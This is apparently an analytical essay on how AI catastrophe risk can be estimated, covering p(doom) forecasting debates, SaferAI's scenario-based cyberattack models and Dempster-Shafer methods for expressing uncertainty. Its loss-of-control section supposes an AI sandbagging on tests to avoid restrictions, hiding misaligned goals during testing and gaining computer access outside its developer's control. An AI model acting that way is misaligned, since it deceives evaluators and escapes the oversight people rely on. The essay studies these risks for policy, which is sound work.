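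Detecting gross exaggeration takes even fewer questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% were the right figure, this would happen only about 5% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to say that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events. But detection gets harder as the probabilities get smaller. Telling a chance of one in 10,000 from one in a million would take tens of thousands of questions.

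Critics have a better argument that doesn't depend on these calculations, which is that success at forecasting one subject doesn't establish expertise in another. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody would take that record as a reason to believe the claim. Similarly, a forecaster who did well on 1,400 questions about floods, coups and bank failures would have shown that she doesn't generally inflate small probabilities, but not that she understands AI.

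Some forecasting projects now cover smaller AI harms as well as catastrophes. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which involves Tetlock and uses AI systems to estimate the chances of AI disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, also includes a smaller-scale AI harm and losses from cybercrime. Researchers can score forecasts about the smaller harms within a few years, and good scores would be evidence of skill at forecasting AI risks. They would be weaker evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, which might happen in a very different way from a billion-pound fraud.

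Researchers can score forecasters without waiting for outcomes by rewarding them for predicting one another's answers. This method worked as well as ordinary scoring on questions about Covid-19 policy. But Narayanan and Kapoor worry that, with so little evidence about AI, forecasters would stay close to published figures and their estimates would converge without anyone having learned anything.

### Whether the estimates are too high

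Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates of extinction from AI are too high. People who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then spend their careers among others who believe it. Within the AI safety community, a high p(doom) seems to have become a way to show commitment to the cause. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, so worry about AI may have attracted some of its members to forecasting. People in these groups rarely get evidence that could correct their estimates, and few people in the tournament changed their minds.

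All of this is plausible, but there are also reasons to expect the opposite bias, toward estimates that are too low. A reader of *AI as Normal Technology* compared AI development to factory farming, a job that vegans don't take. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason not to build it, so a survey of AI developers will miss some of the most worried people. Developers' money and status also depend on the belief that their work is safe. Superforecasters earned their reputations on short-term questions, where it is usually right to predict that nothing dramatic will change. That habit would mislead them if AI did bring dramatic change.

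Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that they find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive. They set these reasons aside because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That may be a fair rule for debating a law, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high. A funder who corrects for only one of the biases could easily make the estimate less accurate.

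Their most technical reason concerns penalties. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event no chance at all gets an infinite penalty if it happens. They infer that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range. But the score is designed so that she does best by reporting her honest overall probability, which they acknowledge is the average of the range. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is 1%:

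0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

She should report 0.1%, even though it is a thousand times the figure she thinks most likely. A funder needs this number because it accounts for the possibility that the larger risk is the real one, though it may look like exaggeration.

### Regulating without a probability

Defenders of forecasting point out that probability estimates have been useful for other unusual events. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine was 34% in mid-December 2021 and reached 70% on 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still ruling an invasion out. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good reason to think one-off events can have probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute. But the forecasters could see troops massing on the border, which is much better evidence than anyone has about extinction from AI.

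A stronger defence of numerical estimates is that they make it harder to be inconsistent. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid at 1%. If the attack then happens, she can't consistently raise her estimate of extinction above one in 10,000, because 1% × 1/10,000 is already one in a million. If she knows that such an attack would make her raise it much further, her original estimate was too low. She can discover this before any attack happens, even if she can't justify the number to anyone else.

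Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that governments have always had to regulate under uncertainty. He mentions climate change, pandemics and genetic modification as areas where they acted without exact probabilities. He is right that the lack of a reliable number is no reason to leave AI unregulated. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that governments should act, but they also advise them to reject restrictions on AI development, and the lack of a number doesn't support that advice either.

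Tokson's alternative is less convincing. When a technology carries a non-trivial risk of catastrophe, he recommends "maximin", choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. This doesn't require exact probabilities, but someone still has to decide which risks are non-trivial, or governments would have to guard against every imaginable disaster. For this, Tokson relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore such surveys. Maximin also can't be used to choose between policies if restrictions could themselves lead to extinction, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, because the worst case is then the same with or without restrictions.

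Tokson also thinks AI extinction has precedents if one breaks it into parts, and that a forecaster can multiply the probabilities of the parts. AI already beats people at chess and Go, companies and human agents often fail to serve the people they work for, and invasive species have wiped out native ones. A reader of AI as Normal Technology tried a multiplication of this sort with five steps. The steps were that someone builds human-level AI, that powerful AI agents arrive before it is easy to make them safe, that their makers fail to give them the right goals, that they are able to take over, and that no friendly AI stops them:

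0.95 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.15 ≈ 0.9%

If the third number were 60% and the last 50%, the answer would be about 9%. Tokson's precedents can't show which estimate is right. He mentions a system that was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted it all because that was quickest. This shows that an AI can pursue the wrong goal, but not how often a system more capable than people would do so.

Tokson objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's legitimacy principle would invalidate a vast number of existing laws. He is right about the principle as they word it, since reasonable people reject the beliefs behind many taxes and drug laws. It seems fairer to require only that the people a law burdens get reasons they can examine. A bare "10%" doesn't meet this requirement, but a detailed argument about how a model could help someone make a pathogen might, with or without a number. A government that decides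 not to regulate also owes reasons to the people who would die in a catastrophe.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's own estimate

The most damaging objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar forecast themselves when they write, at the end of their 2024 essay, that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. This is also a claim about the probability of an unprecedented event, and they offer neither a reference class nor a theory to support it. Readers pointed this out in the comments, and I don't see a good answer. Anyone who thinks the risk can't be estimated well enough to justify restrictions has no basis for saying that restrictions would probably increase it.

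As in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, what matters is how much a policy would change the risk, and p(doom) doesn't show that. Malcolm Sharpe made this point in a comment on the essay in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil. Forecasters can estimate the danger from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect them, then work out how much a deflection programme would help. AI has no obvious equivalent of doing nothing, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway in order to sell them. Sharpe concludes that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless for policy, but this goes too far, because a forecaster can give one probability assuming a particular law passes and another assuming it doesn't. The government needs the difference between the two, though that number is no easier to justify than p(doom).

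In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They added that the effects of policies are uncertain in direction as well as size. They also wrote that limiting access to powerful AI "might" make catastrophic risks worse, which is much easier to defend than their earlier "likely".

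Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished speculative risks, which further research might show to be zero, from other risks. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. Uncertainty about nuclear war is mostly a matter of chance, so more research is unlikely to remove it. This distinction lets them answer a reader who asked whether governments should also ignore security officials who put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons at 5%. They class an AI takeover with the asteroid. But the 2% estimate gave astronomers a good reason to keep measuring YR4. If AI is similar, a rough and speculative probability is a good reason to fund research, which Narayanan and Kapoor support.

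Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice still depends on an unstated estimate. They mostly favour policies that would help however AI turns out, but they also want governments to cautiously promote open models, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Someone who thought superintelligence was close would not accept that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor accept it because they judge people misusing AI and concentrated power to be greater dangers.

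Narayanan and Kapoor have not given up their 2024 argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction", and *At a glance*, a list of their essays that runs to August 2026, still lists the original as foundational. But they now treat the burden of proof as a matter of degree. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. They ask for a stronger justification when a restriction addresses harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens companies rather than the people who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal legislative process. They consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild, and licensing or limits on open models much more demanding.

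This is more workable than a rule against acting on any belief that reasonable people can reject. It also requires a government to weigh how likely a harm is, and how much of it a restriction would prevent, against the restriction's drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor do some of this weighing themselves. They argue that openly available models are only a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain at most that much time, and governments should focus on preparing for attacks instead.

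## The case for estimating risk scenario by scenario

A government that follows this advice has to choose which attacks to prepare for, and a probability of extinction can't help it choose. People who favour scenario-based risk models conclude that it is better to estimate particular paths to harm than the probability of the whole outcome, because people know something about parts of each path. For example, although nobody has a record of AI catastrophes, police forces and security firms have records of ransomware gangs.

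The research organisation SaferAI has developed one of the most detailed versions of this approach, borrowing from methods engineers created for nuclear reactors. Murray and colleagues published it in December 2025 as a sequence of six steps.

### From a scenario to a number

The researchers begin by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations. They discard the implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target. They favour attacks that have happened often, and add a few new ones for variety.

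They then split each scenario into the four factors described earlier: attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage. The chance of success takes the most work, because an attack has many steps. In the ransomware scenario, the criminals have to run their code on the victim's machines (which the researchers thought 50% likely to work), gain an administrator's powers (70%) and collect files worth stealing (90%), among other things. The chance of getting through all three is

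0.50 × 0.70 × 0.90 ≈ 32%

If the attacker needs only one of several routes to work, the analyst multiplies the chances of failure instead. If two independent routes work 30% and 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.70 × 0.80) = 44%. Small steps are easier to judge than large ones, and they show where a defence would help. But an analyst who splits "break into the network" into specific techniques will miss some that an expert judging the whole step might have allowed for.

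The third step is to estimate the baseline from incident reports, past cases and published statistics, and have a specialist review the estimate. To test the review, the researchers altered three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario and warned the reviewer that some figures might be false. His comments on all three were closer to the original figures than to the false ones. This is mildly encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, who knew to look for errors, and the researchers had marked the evidence behind all three original figures as weak.

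Next they choose indicators of how much AI helps criminals. Nobody can observe this directly for a new model, so they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Controlled trials with people would be better evidence, but they cost far more and go out of date when a new model appears, whereas a benchmark is cheap to rerun.

In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmark to the four factors. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and ask questions such as "If this is the hardest task that an AI model can reliably solve, how likely is it that a criminal gang with full access to the model could write the malware?" Experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which produces a curve relating test performance to risk. Each expert first estimates alone, then discusses the answers with the group, then revises the estimate. For every number, the expert gives the lowest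 and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies in the range. These steps follow an established procedure called IDEA, which aims to reduce overconfidence.

The last step combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the ranges that expert gave, and calculates the yearly loss. Repeating this many times shows how likely each level of loss is, given what the experts believe. Because each run uses a single expert, that person's pessimism or optimism affects every factor instead of being averaged with other experts' views.

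The simulation gives a different answer from simply multiplying the best guesses. Multiplying them gave the earlier figure of 2,000 ransomware attempts a year, but the ranges for groups and for attempts per group both stretch further up than down. For quantities like these, the researchers use a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

If the ends of the ranges are absolute limits, the averages are 13.5 groups and about 229 attempts per group each year. Multiplying them gives a total of roughly 3,100 attempts a year, which is more than 50% higher.

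### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that 100 attackers each make 5 attempts a year, that 2% of attempts succeed, and that each success does $1 million of damage:

100 × 5 × 0.02 × $1 million = $10 million a year

With AI there are 150 attackers who each make 8 attempts, 3% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1.2 million of damage:

150 × 8 × 0.03 × $1.2 million = $43.2 million a year

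The uplift is $33.2 million. The total more than quadrupled, although no single factor doubled. The table shows what the yearly loss would be if a safeguard cancelled AI's effect on only one of the four factors.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Loss if a safeguard cancels AI's effect on this factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | $28.8 million |
| Attempts per attacker | 5 | 8 | $27.0 million |
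| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | $28.8 million |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | $36.0 million |

The best of these safeguards stops AI from speeding up attacks, which saves $16.2 million. The four savings add up to $52.2 million, more than the $33.2 million that AI added, because each safeguard leaves less harm for the next one to remove. A defence can also push a factor below its baseline. If firms fixed known weaknesses in their software faster and cut the success rate to 1%, the loss would fall to $14.4 million, lower than with any of the four safeguards, even though this defence has nothing to do with AI.

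Multiplying the factors makes the model useful, but it also compounds errors. In the worst case, each of the four factors is double its true value, so the estimate is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times too high, and the true loss is $2.7 million. If each factor is equally likely to be double or half its true value, and the errors are unrelated, they cancel completely 37.5% of the time, leave the estimate off by a factor of 4 in 50% of cases, and leave it off by a factor of 16 in the other 12.5%. But errors about AI are probably related, because an expert who overrates what a model can do will tend to overrate its effect on all four factors.

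As with the two programmes compared earlier, an error that scales every figure equally does not change the ranking. If the true number of attackers is half what the analyst thinks, both with and without AI, the safeguards keep their order. But the order depends on how much AI changes each factor. If AI raised attempts from 5 to 7 instead of 8, cancelling its effect on the number of attackers or on the success rate would be better than cancelling its effect on attempts.

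The factors also influence each other. A higher success rate would probably tempt more criminals to try, so a defence that lowers the success rate might also reduce the number of attackers. The SaferAI method deals with part of this problem by asking experts for the chance of each step assuming that the previous one succeeded, so that the chances can be multiplied. It doesn't model the link between success and the number of attackers. Jackson and colleagues, who reported in September 2026 on a workshop of 22 experts, explain that analysts usually leave such links out because there are so many and most would have to be guessed. Five factors have 10 possible pairs, and ten factors have 45. Trying to include every dependence may leave an analyst with more uncertainty than ignoring some of them.

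### Nine cyberattacks

In a companion study, Murray and colleagues used this method to build the nine cyberattack models mentioned earlier. The attacks range from fraudulent emails sent by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states, with data theft, ransomware and the sabotage of infrastructure in between.

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine accepted. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium firms. Even that required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, with ranges and reasons, over weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, descriptions of five security specialists and having it answer as each one. A human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

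The ransomware scenario is the only one on which human and simulated experts can be compared. Their estimates of each step's chance of success differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. But the simulated experts gave estimates up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. The human experts also expected AI to raise total losses much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much.

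Neither the human experts nor the simulated experts are an obvious standard for judging the other group. One human expert's estimate for a world with AI was a third of the figure for a world without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less risk from an AI model that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt specified that the model could also solve all the easier ones.

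In the models, expected losses increased in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI systems of 2025. The largest increase was for fraudulent emails, where the simulated experts thought AI would help criminals gather information about their targets and write personal messages. For sabotage of large infrastructure, they thought the AI of 2025 gave no meaningful help with the sophisticated techniques required, but that an AI system able to solve every benchmark task probably would. With systems that capable, expected losses increased further and the estimates were more uncertain.

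The study also broke the increase down by factor, and no single factor explained it across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was not the main cause in any of them. The chance of a successful attack rose in every scenario except data theft and espionage. The researchers found no clear sign that AI would let ransomware criminals move on to bigger, better-defended victims, since successful attacks on small firms rose much more than those on large ones. The evidence for infrastructure was mixed. More attackers went after large facilities, but successful attacks on them rose less than those on small ones.

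The seven-of-nine result can't show what share of all cyberattacks AI makes worse, because the researchers included only scenarios in which they already expected AI to make a difference. The two exceptions, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, are also doubtful. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages even where they hadn't argued that risk would fall.

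The study's indicators are another weakness. It used Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws to find, exploit or repair. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people, so they are least suited to the scenario where the study found the largest increase.

Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact numbers for decisions or treating the results as forecasts. They think the results can help with relative judgments, such as which risks to tackle first. This is reasonable within a single scenario. Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable, because the simulated experts agreed with people about probabilities but gave much lower quantities. If the same is true elsewhere, the models will understate the risk from attacks that AI makes more numerous or more damaging, compared with attacks that it makes more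 likely to succeed, and this can change the ranking.

The results are also about a year old. The researchers ran the final simulations in October 2025, when the best scores they used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Anyone can get a new estimate by putting a newer model's scores into the same curves, without asking the experts to start again. But the curves stop at a model that solves every task in the benchmark. The method can't distinguish between models beyond that point, so the researchers would need harder tests and a new round of expert estimates.

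### Scenarios that nobody listed

The nine scenarios leave out most of the 560 possible combinations, and those combinations include only familiar attackers, methods and targets. The 560 would miss an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars by spreading copies of itself, because each of these elements would be new. Murray and colleagues accept that their selection favours kinds of attack that have happened before, but think new kinds are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

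Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe concluded that many current estimates are lower bounds. A lower bound can be enough for a funder, because if the modelled attacks alone would cost far more than a defence, any attacks left out can only strengthen the case for paying for the defence. A company that wants to show its model is safe to release needs more, because a low total may only mean that the analysts missed the dangerous scenario.

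One response is to search for scenarios more systematically. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that starts from the AI system instead of from known attacks. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace how each could lead to harm, and also work backwards from harms to possible causes. Murray and colleagues object that this can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios, but a less thorough search would miss more of them.

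Wisakanto and colleagues also use broad bands, which cover orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. They think this is as much precision as the evidence allows for new or very rare events. The basic calculation, as Murray and colleagues summarise it, multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. With invented bands, it might look like this:

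Lowest: 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001

Highest: 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

The top of each band is only ten times the bottom, but the combined estimate runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Errors still compound when estimates are given as bands, but the compounding is harder to overlook. An estimate this rough may be enough for a national risk register, but not for a company whose risk threshold falls in the middle of the range.

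*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes having one group of people imagine disasters and another put numbers on them. The proposal is modelled on a 2024 exercise in which the US federal terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The programme specified the street corner, the amount of caesium and the wind direction, and asked insurers what they would have to pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

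For AI, a standing team would write scenarios in similar detail, and insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The writers would then revise the scenarios and add new ones. Carpenter and colleagues sort disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing a scenario moves a disaster out of the third group, so that someone can estimate its risk. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to stay independent of each other, and they expect the pricing to restrain both exaggerated fears and complacency. A vivid story can make an event seem likely, but an underwriter who has to price it will notice how many things must go wrong for it to happen.

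Underwriters would estimate yearly losses with a formula from insurance:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Here N is the number of disasters in the year, Z is the cost of each, and X is the total cost. Letting N and Z vary by chance fills a gap in the SaferAI simulation, which covers the experts' uncertainty about the average loss but not the random variation from year to year. An expected loss of $100 million a year could mean a $10 billion disaster once a century, and a government that had saved only $100 million would be $9.9 billion short.

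The Atlanta exercise supports only half of the proposal, however. Insurers had to assume that the bomb had gone off and estimate the cost, which they can do because they know the value of the buildings and the number of workers in the area. They didn't have to estimate how likely the attack was, and likelihood is the number in dispute for AI. Underwriters may be good at judging likelihood, but the exercise doesn't show that they are.

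### Replacing a guess with an experiment

Benchmark scores, like measured failure rates, are only indirect evidence of real harm. Jackson and colleagues report wide agreement that benchmarks are better evidence that a capability exists than of how much harm it will do. They see expert elicitation partly as a way to make up for tests that measure the wrong thing. If researchers could measure how much AI helps people with a step in a risk scenario, they wouldn't need to ask experts to estimate it.

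In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues measured how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. They had 153 novices attempt tasks in a biology laboratory, some with the help of AI models from mid-2025 and some without. Of those with AI, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Someone modelling an AI-assisted pandemic could use this result instead of an expert's guess.

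This apparently good news rests on very few successes, since the percentages correspond to about 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. A standard 95% interval calculated from those counts runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. In relative terms, AI could have cut the success rate by about four-fifths or nearly tripled it. The trial is good evidence against an expert's guess of a fivefold increase, but not against a guess of a doubling. A trial would need more than 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

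Even this wide interval can be useful for answering a specific question. Murray and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's estimate of how much the chance of an epidemic would rise if AI enabled an extra 10% of science undergraduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. An increase of 10 percentage points lies just outside the trial's interval. But science undergraduates aren't novices, the trial's tasks may not match those in Righetti's scenario, and developers have released better models since mid-2025. The trial also doesn't show how many people would attempt synthesis, or whether they could obtain the materials and spread the pathogen.

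### Checking the whole model

An experiment can check one step of a scenario, but researchers would normally check the total by comparing it with what happened, as insurers compare a flood model with records of floods. Catastrophic AI scenarios have no such records, and the models are meant to help prevent the events that would supply them. Jackson and colleagues describe several partial substitutes.

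In sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one input at a time to see how much the result moves. In the ransomware model, the highest estimate of the number of groups is 40 times the lowest, while the highest estimate of attempts per group is less than seven times the lowest, so better information about the number of groups would do more to narrow the model's estimate. Sensitivity analysis helps researchers decide what to study next, but a model whose results change little when its inputs change can still be wrong.

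Analysts can also build several models with different assumptions. If the estimated loss varies between models but defence A prevents more harm than defence B in all of them, a funder has some reason to choose A. That reason is stronger the more the models differ, because three models that use the same benchmark and the same nine experts will share many errors.

The best check on a risk estimate is a prediction that could turn out false. Murray and colleagues' ransomware model makes at least one, unlike a p(doom) of 10%. It implies that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each gang will make many more attacks that both lock and steal a firm's data. Murray and colleagues expect an increase large enough for security firms to notice. If it doesn't appear, something in the model is wrong. An increase would be harder to interpret, because defences, criminals and AI models all change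 at the same time and other causes could produce the same result.

### Loss of control

Loss of control fits the method much less well. Murray and colleagues expect they can extend the method to it, since a loss-of-control scenario also has an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. But they acknowledge that this risk has no baseline. For attacks on firms, an analyst can start with real figures for the period before criminals had AI and estimate what AI adds. Loss of control to AI can't happen without AI, so the whole estimate has to come from the part of the method with the least evidence behind it. There is also no equivalent of the number of gangs, because nobody knows how many AI systems will try to escape human control, or how often.

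The indicators may also fail, because the method assumes that a model's test scores reflect what it can do. A model might deliberately do badly on the tests to avoid restrictions, which researchers call sandbagging. That would lower every estimate that depends on the scores. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such hidden ability to matter more than any other number in the risk model once analysts include it. Simulated experts make this problem worse, since the analyst would be relying on a language model to judge how dangerous language models are.

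An analyst can still break loss of control into steps, such as an AI hiding the wrong goals during testing and getting access to computers outside the developer's control. But as with the five-step multiplication described earlier, each probability would be a judgment with no record behind it, so multiplying them gives an estimate no better supported than a direct estimate of the whole outcome. The steps themselves are more useful, because they can help people choose safety work without knowing the probability of the whole sequence. Someone who thinks an AI is most likely to fail at hiding its goals can fund better tests, and someone who worries more about outside access can fund computer security.

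## The case for stating uncertainty without a single probability

A funder who compares the steps in this way can choose a project without stating the overall probability of catastrophe. Some researchers also think a single probability is the wrong summary because it hides how much its author doesn't know.

The argument builds on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) to explain why businesses make profits. He used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for chances that they can't, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty. A baker who knows that 2% of her loaves will burn can treat them as an ordinary cost, and so can her competitors, so burnt loaves don't explain why one bakery does better than another. But nobody can measure beforehand the chance that customers will like a new kind of bread, so that uncertainty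 can explain the difference.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance, where people don't even know what kinds of harm to expect. A government faces uncertainty if it can describe human extinction but can't say how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues think advanced AI involves ignorance as well, since nobody has yet imagined many of the harms it could do. Drug regulators, by contrast, usually know what could go wrong with a new drug and where to look for it.

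In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American think tank AEI, Howell (2024) argues that risk management suits older software but not generative models. She reasons that engineers can make older software steadily more precise, whereas generative models vary endlessly and people use them in social systems that nobody fully understands. Rules against known risks can't prevent harms that nobody foresaw. Howell thinks some harm is inevitable while society learns about these systems, so she recommends rules for particular uses, ways to remedy harm afterwards, and insurance.

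This advice is reasonable for harms that people can recover from, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. It doesn't work for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to pay or receive compensation. Insurers also need a rough estimate of how likely a loss is to set a premium, so insurance depends on the number Howell wanted to do without. Some rules do protect against unforeseen harms. For example, a company that keeps an untested model off the internet prevents many harms it never thought of.

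### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn doesn't want experts to give up numbers. He wants them to report the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it and their own ignorance as separate numbers. The mathematics comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which statisticians developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Each expert divides a total of 1 into three parts:

[C, N, I]

C is how certain the expert is that a catastrophe will happen, N is how certain she is that it won't, and I is what she doesn't know. Belief in catastrophe is C, the strength of the evidence for it. Plausibility is 1 − N, what the evidence against it doesn't rule out. The difference between plausibility and belief is I. For the die with one star, two blank faces and three hidden ones, the triplet [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

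The main difference from ordinary probability is that a lack of evidence for something doesn't count as evidence against it. Lohn imagines a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony justifies a belief of 0.8 in his guilt. The remaining 0.2 represents ignorance rather than belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness can still be right.

Lohn calculates a probability from a triplet by leaving out the ignorance:

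p = C ÷ (C + N)

Triplets as different as [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] can therefore give the same probability, 0.25. The first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks the outcome is random, with a one-in-four chance. More research wouldn't change her mind, so a policymaker who trusts her should concentrate on protection. The second expert has almost no evidence either way. Her belief is 0.001 and her plausibility is 0.997, so a policymaker who trusts her has a strong reason to pay for research.

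The triplets can also show where two groups disagree. In the study that Lohn cites, a sceptical group put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. The sceptics might have meant [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree exactly on the strength of the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't claim that they meant this, and the reasons they gave suggest that their beliefs differed too. But the two probabilities alone don't show where the groups disagree, so he advises policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

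### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and each is otherwise certain that there will be none. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Lohn first multiplies to find where they agree and where they conflict:

Both expect catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03

Both expect none: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

Conflict: (0.15 × 0.80) + (0.85 × 0.20) = 0.29

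An analyst who uses Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03 ÷ 0.71 = 0.042, and plausibility is the same because no ignorance is left. Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance, so the triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Which rule is suitable depends on why the experts disagree. Yager's rule is suitable if they disagree because each has only part of the relevant knowledge, whereas Dempster's rule assumes that they really know what they claim to know.

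Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles and reacted differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which gives a figure between their two estimates. The result changes again if the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance rather than certainty that nothing will happen.

| How the analyst treats the two experts | Belief | Plausibility |
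|---|---|---|
| Independent, remainder is certainty of no catastrophe, Dempster's rule | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Independent, remainder is certainty of no catastrophe, Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Same evidence, remainder is certainty of no catastrophe, logarithmic pooling | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Independent, remainder is ignorance, either rule | 0.32 | 1 |

So belief in catastrophe can be anywhere from 3% to 32%, although the experts' certainty in catastrophe is 15% and 20% throughout.

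Dempster's 0.042 also depends on a starting point that is easy to miss. It is the answer that Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives to someone who starts at 50%. From there, both experts are evidence against catastrophe, which is why the combined figure is lower than either of theirs. But suppose both experts started at 1%, and separate pieces of evidence moved one of them up to 15% and the other up to 20%. Each has then found evidence *for* catastrophe, and the combined odds are

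(0.15 ÷ 0.85) × (0.20 ÷ 0.80) ÷ (0.01 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 4.4

which is a probability of about 81%. An analyst who doesn't ask the experts where they started can't tell whether their evidence supports 4% or 81%.

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In his example, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, with a combined weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Under the rule, the analyst discards all the conflicting combinations and scales 0.0001 up to 1. This makes the tumour certain, though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

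Defenders of the rule can reply that its answer follows from what the doctors said. Each had ruled out the other's diagnosis completely, and if both are right about that, a tumour is the only possibility left. If the analyst instead allows for error by treating each doctor as 90% reliable and assigning the rest to ignorance, belief in the tumour drops to about 1%, and meningitis and concussion get about 47% each. This avoids the odd result, but it also means that a small judgement about reliability can move the answer from 100% to 1%. An analyst could face the same problem with AI experts who are each sure of a different kind of catastrophe. Lohn acknowledges that such paradoxes, and the variety of rules, are an important shortcoming.

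### How much the conventions decide

Lohn's formula for turning a triplet into a probability deserves the same scrutiny. It works well for the die, where it gives 1/3, because the visible faces are a reasonable guide to the hidden ones. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], it amounts to assuming that the missing 99.6% of the evidence would split between catastrophe and no catastrophe in the same ratio as the 0.4% at hand. An analyst who splits the ignorance equally instead gets

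0.001 + (0.996 ÷ 2) = 0.499
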